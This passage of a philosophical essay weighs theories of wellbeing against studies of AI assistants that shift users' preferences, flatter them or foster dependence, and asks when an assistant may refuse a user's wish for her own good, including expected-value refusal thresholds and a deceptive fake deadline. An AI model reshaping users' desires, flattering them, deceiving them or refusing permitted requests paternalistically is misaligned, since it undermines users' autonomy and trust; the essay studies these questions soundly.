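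But antifrustrationism has implications that are very hard to accept. The best possible score is zero, which a person who never wanted anything would also get. A joyful life in which every wish came true would therefore be no better than an empty one, and it would be worse if a single small wish went unfulfilled. Fehige accepts that a life with even one frustrated desire is not worth living. Singer considered adding a fixed amount to everyone's score, but conceded that this seems ad hoc. The addition would also raise the empty life's score by as much as the joyful one's.

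The rule makes removing a desire as good as fulfilling it, which leads to another bad result. Hemmerich imagines Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, or she could take a pill that is certain to remove her longing. Under antifrustrationism, she should take the pill, because the escape might fail. She would then be like Elster's fox, who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, except that she could probably have got what she wanted.

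The other three rules have the opposite problem. They imply that a person would benefit from acquiring desires that are already satisfied, such as a desire that one and one make two. An assistant could then improve someone's life by making her passionate about arithmetic. It is less absurd to say that a person gains by coming to appreciate friends she had taken for granted. But it is hard to explain why that is better than a passion for arithmetic without saying that friends are more worth wanting or that appreciating them is more enjoyable.

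A middle position gives existing desires a special status. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts Richard Arneson's story about a man who loves his husband, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of them and spend his days happily reading about science. By stipulation, he would enjoy his new life more and have more of his desires fulfilled over his lifetime. He doesn't want the pill, and St. Jules thinks taking it would be worse for him, because his new life would be better only by the standards of attitudes the pill created.

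St. Jules describes a preference-affecting view, which holds that satisfying the preferences people have is good, but creating satisfied ones is neither good nor bad in itself. Unlike antifrustrationism, some versions can hold that Beth should try the tunnel, because removing her desire to be free would not count as satisfying it. The drawback is that people often acquire their best desires by accident. If a woman moves to the coast for work and falls in love with sailing, years of sailing seem to make her life better, even though she had no wish to sail before she moved. St. Jules considers a compromise in which new desires count if the gain is large enough, but rejects it because it still imposes too much on the person. Under that compromise, the sailing would at least count as a gain for her.

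### When the assistant changes what it serves

These questions become practical if serving people's wishes also changes those wishes. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) made an early argument that it would, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. A system that aims for people's approval can either meet their complicated goals or simplify those goals, which is often easier. They argue that such systems will therefore tend to change what people intend over time, even if the systems are truthful and have no goals of their own. By "agency" they mean, roughly, having several valuable goals to choose from and being able to achieve them, which they compare to Sen's and Nussbaum's capabilities.

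Simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four options illustrate this. In the first simulation, the options gave rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so each was worth 1 on average. The person chose at random while a learning agent observed and estimated which option was best. Although the options were equally good on average, the agent favoured some over others, ranking them first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time respectively over ten runs of 10,000 choices.

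In the second simulation, random outside influences changed how much a person valued each of four options. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four with similar frequency. The researchers then added an agent that recommended whichever option it thought the person valued most, and each recommendation slightly increased how much the person valued that option. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option. An agent that knew only the person's original values still narrowed the person's choices, though less. A fixed limit on how far the agent could shift a value largely prevented this narrowing.

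Such a small nudge can have this effect because nudges in one direction accumulate, while random influences tend to cancel out. After 10,000 steps, the nudges add up to 50 full-sized influences. But the rule that recommending an option makes people value it more is built into the simulation. The agent doesn't discover this as a way to win approval, so the result is better evidence that small influences build up than that helpful systems will learn to exert them.

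The simulated person received far more total reward with the agent's influence than without it, because the remaining option had become so valuable to them. By the measure of fulfilled preferences, losing the other three options was therefore a success, which is particularly relevant to Mara.

Mitelut and colleagues concede that they do not explain how to make an AI pursue the right goals, and that tracking how each action affects everyone's future options may be computationally impossible. Requiring such tracking would also slow AI development, and they have no solution to that. They agree in part that some drives, such as hunger, are very hard to change. They worry mostly about goals that people acquire through living with others, and the desire for friends may fall between these two kinds.

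### What happens to real users

Researchers have since measured such changes in experiments. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after this period, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and separately whether they would choose to do so with a human.

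| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who talked about impersonal matters hardly changed, so daily use of an AI does not explain the shift by itself. The content of the conversations seems to matter. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, although this is only a correlation.

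Even a single conversation changed whom people wanted to talk to next. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues had participants choose between an AI and a human stranger to talk to about an emotional experience, then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

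Participants who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so their preference may have changed because they corrected a mistaken belief. If so, the informed-desire theory implies that the new preference is a better guide to their good than the old one. But five minutes with a chatbot can show someone that it is supportive without showing how years of relying on it would affect her friendships. The study also measured only what people said they would choose, and did not track whom they actually turned to or their wellbeing.

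Other recent results suggest that some changes are brief and some preferences are stable. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 American adults, found that discussing a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. A temporary shift can still matter if the person makes an important decision while it lasts. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people reread what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But these preferences were about chatbots, and someone could keep the same view of how a chatbot should behave and still come to want to see her friends less.

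Mara's complete loss of interest in friends is therefore much more extreme than anything these studies found. But they do show that an assistant can move people's desires in that direction without being instructed to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is then unclear what aligning an AI with a person's preferences means, since the AI could serve the old preferences or the new.

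### Did the assistant wrong Mara?

Hedonism and the summative desire theory both imply that the contented withdrawal makes Mara better off, so on either theory the assistant cannot have wronged her by lowering her wellbeing. An antifrustrationist would not count her satisfying evenings as a gain or the disappearance of her desire for friends as a loss.

On a preference-affecting view, Mara can be worse off because she began with a desire to keep her friends, and satisfying a desire that the assistant produced cannot make up for frustrating it. Informed-desire and ideal-advisor theories each give conflicting answers, because her informed selves from before and after the change disagree. The origin of her desires might settle the conflict, since the later Mara owes her outlook to the assistant and her approval is therefore weak evidence in favour of the change. But a pupil who loves music owes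 that love to her teacher, and we don't dismiss her gratitude. One could answer that the teacher gave the pupil something worth loving while the assistant left Mara with less, but that answer relies on an objective-list theory.

On an objective-list theory, Mara is worse off because she has lost her friends and stopped learning. These losses would be just as great if her friends had all emigrated and she had got used to living alone, although nobody would have wronged her. The way her desires changed can be bad for her in itself only if the list includes autonomy. Hooker's standard for autonomy would count against an assistant that deliberately shaped her values to keep her dependent, but probably not against one that only kept her company when she asked. Nussbaum would also ask whether Mara could still make friends if she chose to. If she could, she has kept the capability but stopped using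 it.

One can also hold that the assistant wronged Mara without making her worse off. St. Jules finds this puzzling because a rule against changing people's desires would sometimes forbid doing what is better for them, but other familiar moral rules do the same. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him even if the operation improves his health, because the decision was the patient's. Hedonists and desire theorists can both accept this, as long as they don't think wellbeing is all that matters morally.

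The two explanations differ on whether the assistant could have avoided doing wrong by telling Mara at the start where the evenings would lead and continuing only if she agreed. If the wrong lies in how her desires changed, that would have been enough, even if she later lost every friend. If the wrong lies in the loss of her friends, her agreement would not have made that loss any smaller. In Mara's case the assistant would have had to stop either way, because she would have objected.

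## Evidence on whether people fare better when they get what they want

Mara's figures for pleasure and desire are stipulated. Researchers who study real people cannot observe wellbeing directly, so they usually record people's mood, life satisfaction or choices. In a randomised trial, they can also estimate how a group would have fared, on average, without the treatment. But whether better mood or higher reported satisfaction amounts to more wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is, which trials do not measure.

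### What each measure assumes

Measures of mood suit hedonism best. In the most thorough method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how each one felt, which takes about 40 minutes. Large surveys mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, because that question takes under half a minute.

Economists have traditionally relied on people's choices to judge what makes them better off. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) explain in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that this approach assumes a desire theory and fails when choosing itself affects how a person feels. In one of their examples, Norma always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty if she kept it all, but she secretly wishes someone else would decide to give her everything. Anyone who relied on her choices to decide on her behalf would wrongly split the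 money. Bernheim and colleagues don't think that happiness or satisfaction scores solve the problem, because people's choices show that they care about other feelings too.

The contented withdrawal shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Theory it suits best | What it would record for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Hedonism | A gain, since her pleasure is 26 instead of 20 |
| Life satisfaction | Global desire theory | Probably no loss, since she objects to nothing afterwards |
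| Choices | Actual-desire theory | A gain, since she keeps choosing the evenings |
| Friendships and learning | Objective-list theory | A loss |

Some social scientists treat life satisfaction as wellbeing itself, and philosophers usually count this as a separate theory. But one can argue that it is the global desire theory under another name:

1. On the life-satisfaction theory, a person's wellbeing is her own judgement of how her life is going overall.
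2. To make this judgement, she has to compare her life with how she wants it to go overall.
3. On the global desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that it goes as she wants overall.
4. Therefore, the two theories agree about how well her life is going.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes the two theories because a person can be satisfied with her life while wrongly believing that she has what she wants. One reply is that either theory can be stated in terms of her beliefs or the facts. Premise 2 is more doubtful as a description of surveys, since someone might answer by comparing her life with her neighbour's or with how it was last year. But the survey question lets people apply their own standards, so it is closer to a desire theory than a question about mood is.

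### Predicting one's own feelings

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues asked assistant professors at an American university to predict how happy they would be, on a seven-point scale, in the first few years after getting or being refused tenure. The assistant professors predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. Among former assistant professors who had been through the decision in the previous five years, those who got tenure reported about 5.2 and those who didn't about 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

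The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of 2.5 points, but the actual difference seems to have been about 0.5. They overestimated the benefit, but the study gives no reason to think they were wrong to expect one. Mara's mistake is worse, because her post leaves her less happy than she would have been without it. The study also compared different people, so some of the gap may come from differences between them.

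Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of the error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Someone who is asked how she will feel in general after an election tends to answer how she will feel about the election. Weeks later, when she may be thinking about other things, the researchers ask how she feels in general. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event itself both times, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Gilbert and Wilson defended the original finding against this criticism.

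If Levine is right, people understand their own emotions better than Gilbert and Wilson suggested, but this is of limited help to someone making a decision. Mara may predict correctly how pleased she will be whenever she thinks about having won the post. But a hedonist cares about how Mara will feel all day, including the many hours when she is thinking about something else. If she assumes she will be that pleased all day, she will still expect too much from the post.

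### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

People sometimes choose one option even though they expect another to make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 Americans hypothetical choices and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six.

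On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they usually did so in the same direction:

| Choice | People asked | Chose the second option but expected the first to be better for their happiness or satisfaction | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Patients in a waiting room | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Representative sample of adults | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Students | 23% | 1% |
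| Interesting work or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. In every scenario that set money against something else, people chose the money more often than they predicted it would make them happier. Choices rarely differed from predictions when the options were fruit, but often did for the kinds of decision that students named as important in their lives. So the average of 83% probably overstates the agreement for a decision like Mara's.

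Asking the same person both questions may have encouraged some people to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each question to a separate group, the average difference between the shares favouring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The choices were also imaginary. But in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, the same researchers surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked real hospital training posts. The students' rankings and their expected wellbeing again implied substantially different trade-offs.

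A hedonist has to say that people who correctly predict their happiness and choose the less happy option make themselves worse off. A desire theorist can disagree, because people may want other things more than happiness. In the student data, happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status also helped to predict it. Only 7% of the students said that any choices they had made against their predicted happiness were mistakes. For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 people. Family wellbeing, financial security and health mattered more to these people than happiness or life satisfaction did.

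The desire theories need not count every such choice as a benefit. On the summative version, the well-paid job could end up frustrating more desires than it fulfils, and 23% of the students thought they would regret choosing against their expected happiness. A student who gives up happiness for her family's sake may also be making a sacrifice, much as Mara does in the knowing gift.

Among the patients, predicted life satisfaction did not match choice 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. The medical students' answers showed a similar pattern. We would expect this if people judge their satisfaction by what they want from life, but it doesn't show that the life-satisfaction and global desire theories are identical.

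### Paying people to leave Facebook

Surveys of predicted happiness can't show whether people would be happier without something they choose every day. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by having a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. According to Stanford's summary of the study, the researchers first asked 2,844 users how much money they would accept to do this.

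The users who left Facebook reported greater subjective wellbeing than those who stayed. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Many continued to use Facebook less after the four weeks ended.

After the break, the researchers again asked users what payment they would accept to stay off Facebook. The amount had fallen by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual economic methods may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users, because these methods rely on what people would need to be paid to give it up.

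Allcott and colleagues (2025) report that, in larger experiments before the 2020 election, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with a group that left for only the first week. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, but Reason (2025) points out that this result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for having tested several effects.

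People's wish to keep using Facebook seems to be a slightly misleading guide to their mood. The 14% drop is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns what people want after trying life without Facebook. Some may have learned that it was better than they feared, and others may have lost the habit.

### Advice from an assistant

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that comes closer to Mara's situation. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

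Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem with the model, and the ninth talked about hobbies or interests. The eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. A second model screened every reply for harmful advice, so the results may not apply to assistants without this safeguard.

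Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed even the advice that would have the most serious consequences.

The advice did not leave people better off by the researchers' measure, a single score combining questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, life satisfaction and social life. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the second session the difference was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. By then, people who had had either kind of conversation were at roughly the level where they started.

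People who followed their advice did improve more than people who didn't. But this was equally true in the hobby group, where the advice might have been to try a new board game. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Or acting on almost any suggestion may do people some good.

This is weak evidence about fulfilled wishes because the researchers did not track whether participants got the job or saved the relationship after talking about their problem. A 20-minute conversation may also be too little to change someone's life in three weeks, and newer models may give better advice.

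### What the control group changes

A trial of an app called Flourish seems to contradict these results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students either to get the app, which includes a chatbot called Sunnie, or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also became less lonely and felt they belonged more at their university. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

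The two trials use different comparison groups, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Suppose any friendly conversation with a chatbot raises someone's score by 3 points and advice adds nothing further. A trial that compares advice with a waiting list will find a benefit of 3 points, but a trial that compares it with a chat about hobbies will find none. The first tests whether using the assistant is better than not using it, and the second tests whether the advice itself helps.

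Cachia and colleagues accept that, because they had no group using another app, part of their effect could come from participants feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers. Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without conversation, so their trial can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without any.

The control group probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The students used Flourish on about three and a half days a week, and it encouraged them to, for example, compliment a friend or go for a walk. An app that prompts people to engage with each other might benefit them in a way that a single conversation about a problem does not.

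The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows the same effect of changing the comparison. People who discussed emotional topics with the AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation at the start of the month, however, they were no worse off. (The researchers did not assign people at random between one conversation and a month of them, so the second comparison is less reliable.)

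### Assistants that people prefer

More recent work has tested whether people do well with the kind of AI assistant they would choose. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the version that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

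In a separate trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to talk with one of these three versions for three weeks or to use no AI. People with the agreeable version felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and the versions made no difference to their general mood.

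A hedonist would therefore find little wrong with the popular choice so far. Someone who values friendship for its own sake might be more worried, because the agreeable version made people feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which seemed to explain part of the drop in social satisfaction. But the drop was only about a fifth of a point, and people can be a little less satisfied with their friends without losing them.

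Few studies last long enough to show what happens after people get what they want. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI over five days. They found people's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. But they mainly studied closeness, reliance and regret about sharing information, and did not ask whether people's lives went better.

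*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This is the nearest real parallel to Mara's contented withdrawal, and it supports the hedonist's suspicion that people who withdraw in real life seldom end up with a 26. But these users chose to have a companion, so something else, such as an illness, may have led them to see fewer people and feel worse. Almost two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, although the researchers used a statistical correction for this.

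### Small averages and individual lives

Where these studies find that people fare worse with what they want, the average difference is small. For social media it is a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference for advice. In hypothetical choices, people usually pick the option they expect to make them happier. These findings don't justify treating most of what people ask for as a threat to their wellbeing.

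A small average effect can hide large harms to a few people. If leaving Facebook improved one user's mood by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for nine others, the average improvement would be 0.06, the same as if all ten had gained slightly. Kirk and colleagues looked at individual participants and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, whereas 45% came to both want and like it more. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is only a rough guide. Luettgau and colleagues found that depression or anxiety had become clearly worse for about 6 to 8% of people in every group, including those who had talked about their hobbies, so the advice doesn't seem to have been the cause.

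None of these trials granted an important wish to some people and refused it to others, and most ended within six weeks. Such a short trial would be unlikely to show that Mara's move abroad was a mistake, because her first month there might go well.

Better trials would make these estimates more accurate, but they would not settle which theory of wellbeing is true. The people who left Facebook were in a slightly better mood, which a hedonist counts as a small gain. They also saw more of their friends but knew less about the news, so an objective-list theorist has to weigh the gain in friendship against the loss of knowledge. An actual-desire theorist would want to know how many of the participants' wishes went unfulfilled during those four weeks, including the wish to log in. An informed-desire theorist may learn the most from the 14% drop, since it is some evidence of what people want once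 they know what a month without Facebook is like.

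## Whether a harmful wish gives an assistant reason to refuse

Even if Mara's assistant could foresee that the post abroad would make her life worse, it would need another reason to refuse to help her apply. Roger Crisp points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. On some interpretations, John Stuart Mill came close to combining a demanding objective list theory of wellbeing with a strict ban on interfering in how people live.

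An argument for refusing therefore needs two premises:

1. Fulfilling the wish would leave Mara worse off.
2. An assistant should refuse a wish if fulfilling it would leave its principal worse off.
3. Therefore, the assistant should refuse.

Theories of wellbeing are relevant to premise 1. Premise 2 is a moral claim, and two hedonists who agree completely about Mara's wellbeing can still disagree about premise 2.

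### Is a refusal paternalistic?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another: he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he thinks it will make her better off or otherwise promote her good. An assistant that secretly deleted Mara's application to spare her a bad move would meet all three. If it only declined to help, she could still write the application herself, so it is less clear that refusing would interfere with her liberty or autonomy.

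Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, discusses a similar case. Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. If her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home, he violates her property rights. If she has no car and needs to borrow Rob's, he has every right to hide his own keys, yet many people would still call this paternalistic. Groll explains this by arguing that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Other people need some kind of permission to do so, though they can often presume it, as when they give someone a present.

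An assistant that refuses to help Mara for her own good is like Rob hiding his own car keys from Fatima. It may have a weaker case than Rob, because he doesn't keep his car for Fatima's benefit, whereas Mara has the assistant so that it will act for her. Refusing for another reason, such as harm to a third person, would not be paternalistic.

Mara could also give the assistant permission in advance to hold back a resignation letter, by telling it never to send one on the day she wrote it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of help "consented guidance". Such guidance is harder to apply if she writes a letter, says she has changed her mind about the rule, and wants the letter sent at once.

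### Why the decision may still be Mara's

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the argument for paternalism as the claim that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Mill thought a person's authority over her own life was a very good reason not to, writing that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign".

Knowing better than someone else what is good for them does not give a person the authority to guide their choices. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina is a better judge than Ursula of where Ursula should study, and Ursula may well admit it. But Ursula would not agree that this entitles Tina to guide her choice, and she has grounds for resentment if Tina guides it anyway.

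In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) explains what such authority requires, using the example of Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to get enough nutrition. Bob understands the small risks and large benefits of the operation, but refuses it. His doctor could take his refusal seriously, weigh it against the benefits, and operate anyway. Groll thinks a competent patient's will should settle the matter rather than count as just one consideration among others. The doctor may still try to change Bob's mind.

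Van Oosterum calls this approach the "exclusionary strategy", because it excludes a person's own good from the reasons for overriding her. On this view, the harm that Mara would suffer gives the assistant a reason to warn her but not a reason to refuse. That fits Bob's case well, but it seems implausible that even a very great harm could never justify a small interference. Groll's view of rights allows exceptions. He claims only that overriding a competent adult for her own good always wrongs her to some extent, and other considerations could outweigh that wrong.

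Another argument is that choosing is itself valuable. If part of Mara's good is to be an independent agent whom others respect, a refusal takes away some of the wellbeing it aims to protect. Dworkin notes that measuring people's health or income is then not enough to find out whether paternalism benefits them. This argument depends on a theory of wellbeing, since a hedonist would count Mara's independence only if it made her life more pleasant.

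Mill also argued that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. Outsiders have to rely on generalisations, which may be false or may not fit the particular person. An assistant might know that most newcomers to a city are lonely in their first year, but this may not apply to Mara if she grew up moving house every two years and made friends each time.

### When the assistant plainly knows more

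Mill's argument from knowledge fails when the outsider knows better. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly imagines someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink of the same colour. Respect for his choice is no reason to let him drink it, because he has not chosen to drink antifreeze.

Even most opponents of paternalism would accept soft paternalism, which allows interference to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. If we cannot make him understand the danger, we may hold him back, but a soft paternalist would let him go on if he already knew about it. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

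Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If a man wants to jump from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist would restrain him, since he is wrong about the facts. If he wants to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would restrain him, on the grounds that he is wrong about what matters. An assistant may well know more than Mara about rents, visas or drug interactions, but it is much harder to show that it knows more than she does about whether solitude is worth having.

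Conly goes further than the antifreeze case and defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. But a democratically elected government would make these laws, and voters could remove it. A company that trained its assistant to refuse unwise requests would have no mandate from voters, although its decision might affect as many people as a law.

Mill also allowed less interference when the harm was uncertain. He thought we could pull a man back from a bridge we knew to be unsafe if there was no time to warn him. But if there was only a risk, he thought we should warn the man and let him decide whether to cross. Mara's move is a risk, and there is plenty of time to warn her.

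### How confident would the assistant have to be?

Someone who does not think that Mara's will settles the matter can weigh the risks on each side. Suppose that granting a wish would cost her 10 units of wellbeing if the assistant's doubt is right, and refusing it would cost her 6 if the doubt is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the doubt is right, the expected costs are:

- complying: 10*p*
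- refusing: 6(1 − *p*)

These are equal when 16*p* = 6, so refusing breaks even at a confidence of 37.5%. If the assistant had this confidence about 1,000 requests and refused them all, it would spare 375 people a loss of 10 units each, and the other 625 would lose 6 units each. Both totals are 3,750 units.

The threshold is surprisingly low. At 40%, the assistant should refuse, even though it thinks the wish is probably harmless. One explanation is that the calculation gives no value to choosing. Suppose a refusal costs Mara a further *c* units because it takes a decision out of her hands, whether or not the decision was a good one. Refusing then breaks even at (6 + *c*)/16:

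| Value of choosing (*c*) | Confidence at which refusing breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 100% |

If *c* is greater than 10, refusing is never worthwhile for a harm of this size. The threshold falls again for a much larger harm. If the wish would leave her 100 worse off and *c* is 4, refusing breaks even when the probability of harm is 10/106, or about 9%. This helps to explain why we would snatch away the antifreeze without being sure what was in the bottle.

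A refusal may also fail to prevent the harm, because Mara can use another service. If there is an even chance that she will, refusing prevents only half the expected harm and forfeits half the expected benefit. If the refusal is just as disrespectful as before, so that *c* remains 4, the threshold rises from 62.5% to 87.5%.

Groll would presumably object to all these sums because, even when *c* is high, they make Mara's will something to weigh against her good, which is how Bob's doctor treated Bob's will.

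### Between complying and refusing

An assistant that has doubts about Mara's move can do several things besides complying or refusing:

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Send the application | Does nothing to prevent a mistake |
| Inform | Tell her that many newcomers are lonely | She may not take it in |
| Ask | Ask how she expects to spend her weekends there | Tiresome if it happens with every request |
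| Suggest a delay or a reversible version | Suggest asking for unpaid leave before she resigns | She may lose the post while she waits |
| Decline | Refuse to help with the application | Puts the assistant's judgement in place of hers |

Informing Mara is the least contested response, because the assistant need not decide which life is better for her, and she keeps all her options. Dworkin says that a warning label on cigarettes does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy at all. The theories of wellbeing support informing her for different reasons. A hedonist can value the facts because they help Mara predict what she will enjoy, and a desire theorist can value them because they help her avoid frustrating her later desires. On the informed-desire and ideal-advisor theories, her reaction to the facts is evidence of what is good for her. Many objective-list theorists count knowledge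 and autonomy as goods in themselves.

There are exceptions. A hedonist, for example, might prefer that Mara never hear a painful truth she can do nothing about. Such exceptions should be rare when she faces a decision she can still change. Every theory can also usually support asking a question or suggesting a delay, as long as Mara can say no and the delay does her little harm. No theory supports always complying or always declining.

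Suppose a warning causes a loss of 0.5 in time and annoyance, and changes the minds of half the people who are making a mistake and nobody else. The expected loss from informing is then 0.5 + 5*p*. Informing is better than silently complying if *p* is above 10%, and better than refusing if *p* is below 50%. If choosing has a value of 4, informing is better than refusing if *p* is below about 86%.

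Mara's response to the warning is also evidence. Suppose the assistant was 50% confident that she was making a mistake before it warned her, and she still wants the post. Since half of the people making a mistake would have changed their minds by now, its confidence should fall to 33%. This is below the original threshold of 37.5%, so the assistant should now help her, even if choosing has no value. This is a reason to make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice, and *SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle that a model should do so.

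Informing someone is not always neutral. Dworkin notes that people are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. People may also treat an assistant's opinion as a ruling. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. Users asked it "is this okay" and often adopted its standards as their own. If Mara would do whatever the assistant recommended, its advice might direct her life more effectively than a refusal would.

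The assistant can reduce this problem by giving her both versions of a statistic and saying why it is raising the subject. Openness need not make a suggestion less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option affected people's choices just as much when they knew someone had picked it to influence them.

Pretending to help would be worse than refusing openly. If the assistant falsely told Mara that the deadline had passed, she would not know that anyone had interfered, and would have no reason to look for help elsewhere.

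### If nobody knows which theory is true

An assistant may be unsure both about the facts and about what makes a life go well. Suppose it is 80% sure that long evenings of conversation would end Mara's friendships, and it gives a 50% chance to theories on which losing them would leave her worse off even if she didn't mind. Its confidence that the evenings would harm her is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the harm is as large as in the earlier example, 40% is just enough to justify refusing if choosing has no value, but not if choosing has a value of 4.

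This calculation covers only whether she would be worse off. To include how much better or worse off she would be, the assistant could weight the gain or loss under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose it assigns 70% to hedonism and 30% to an objective-list theory. The contented withdrawal is a gain of 6 under hedonism. If it is a loss of 4 under the list theory, the weighted result is (0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 4) = +3, which favours the withdrawal.

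But nothing fixes the size of a unit on the list theorist's scale. We could multiply all the theory's figures by 10 without changing the order of lives or the ratios between their values, but the weighted result would become 4.2 − 12 = −7.8, which counts against the withdrawal. Until we know how much friendship is worth one unit of pleasure, the calculation can give either answer.

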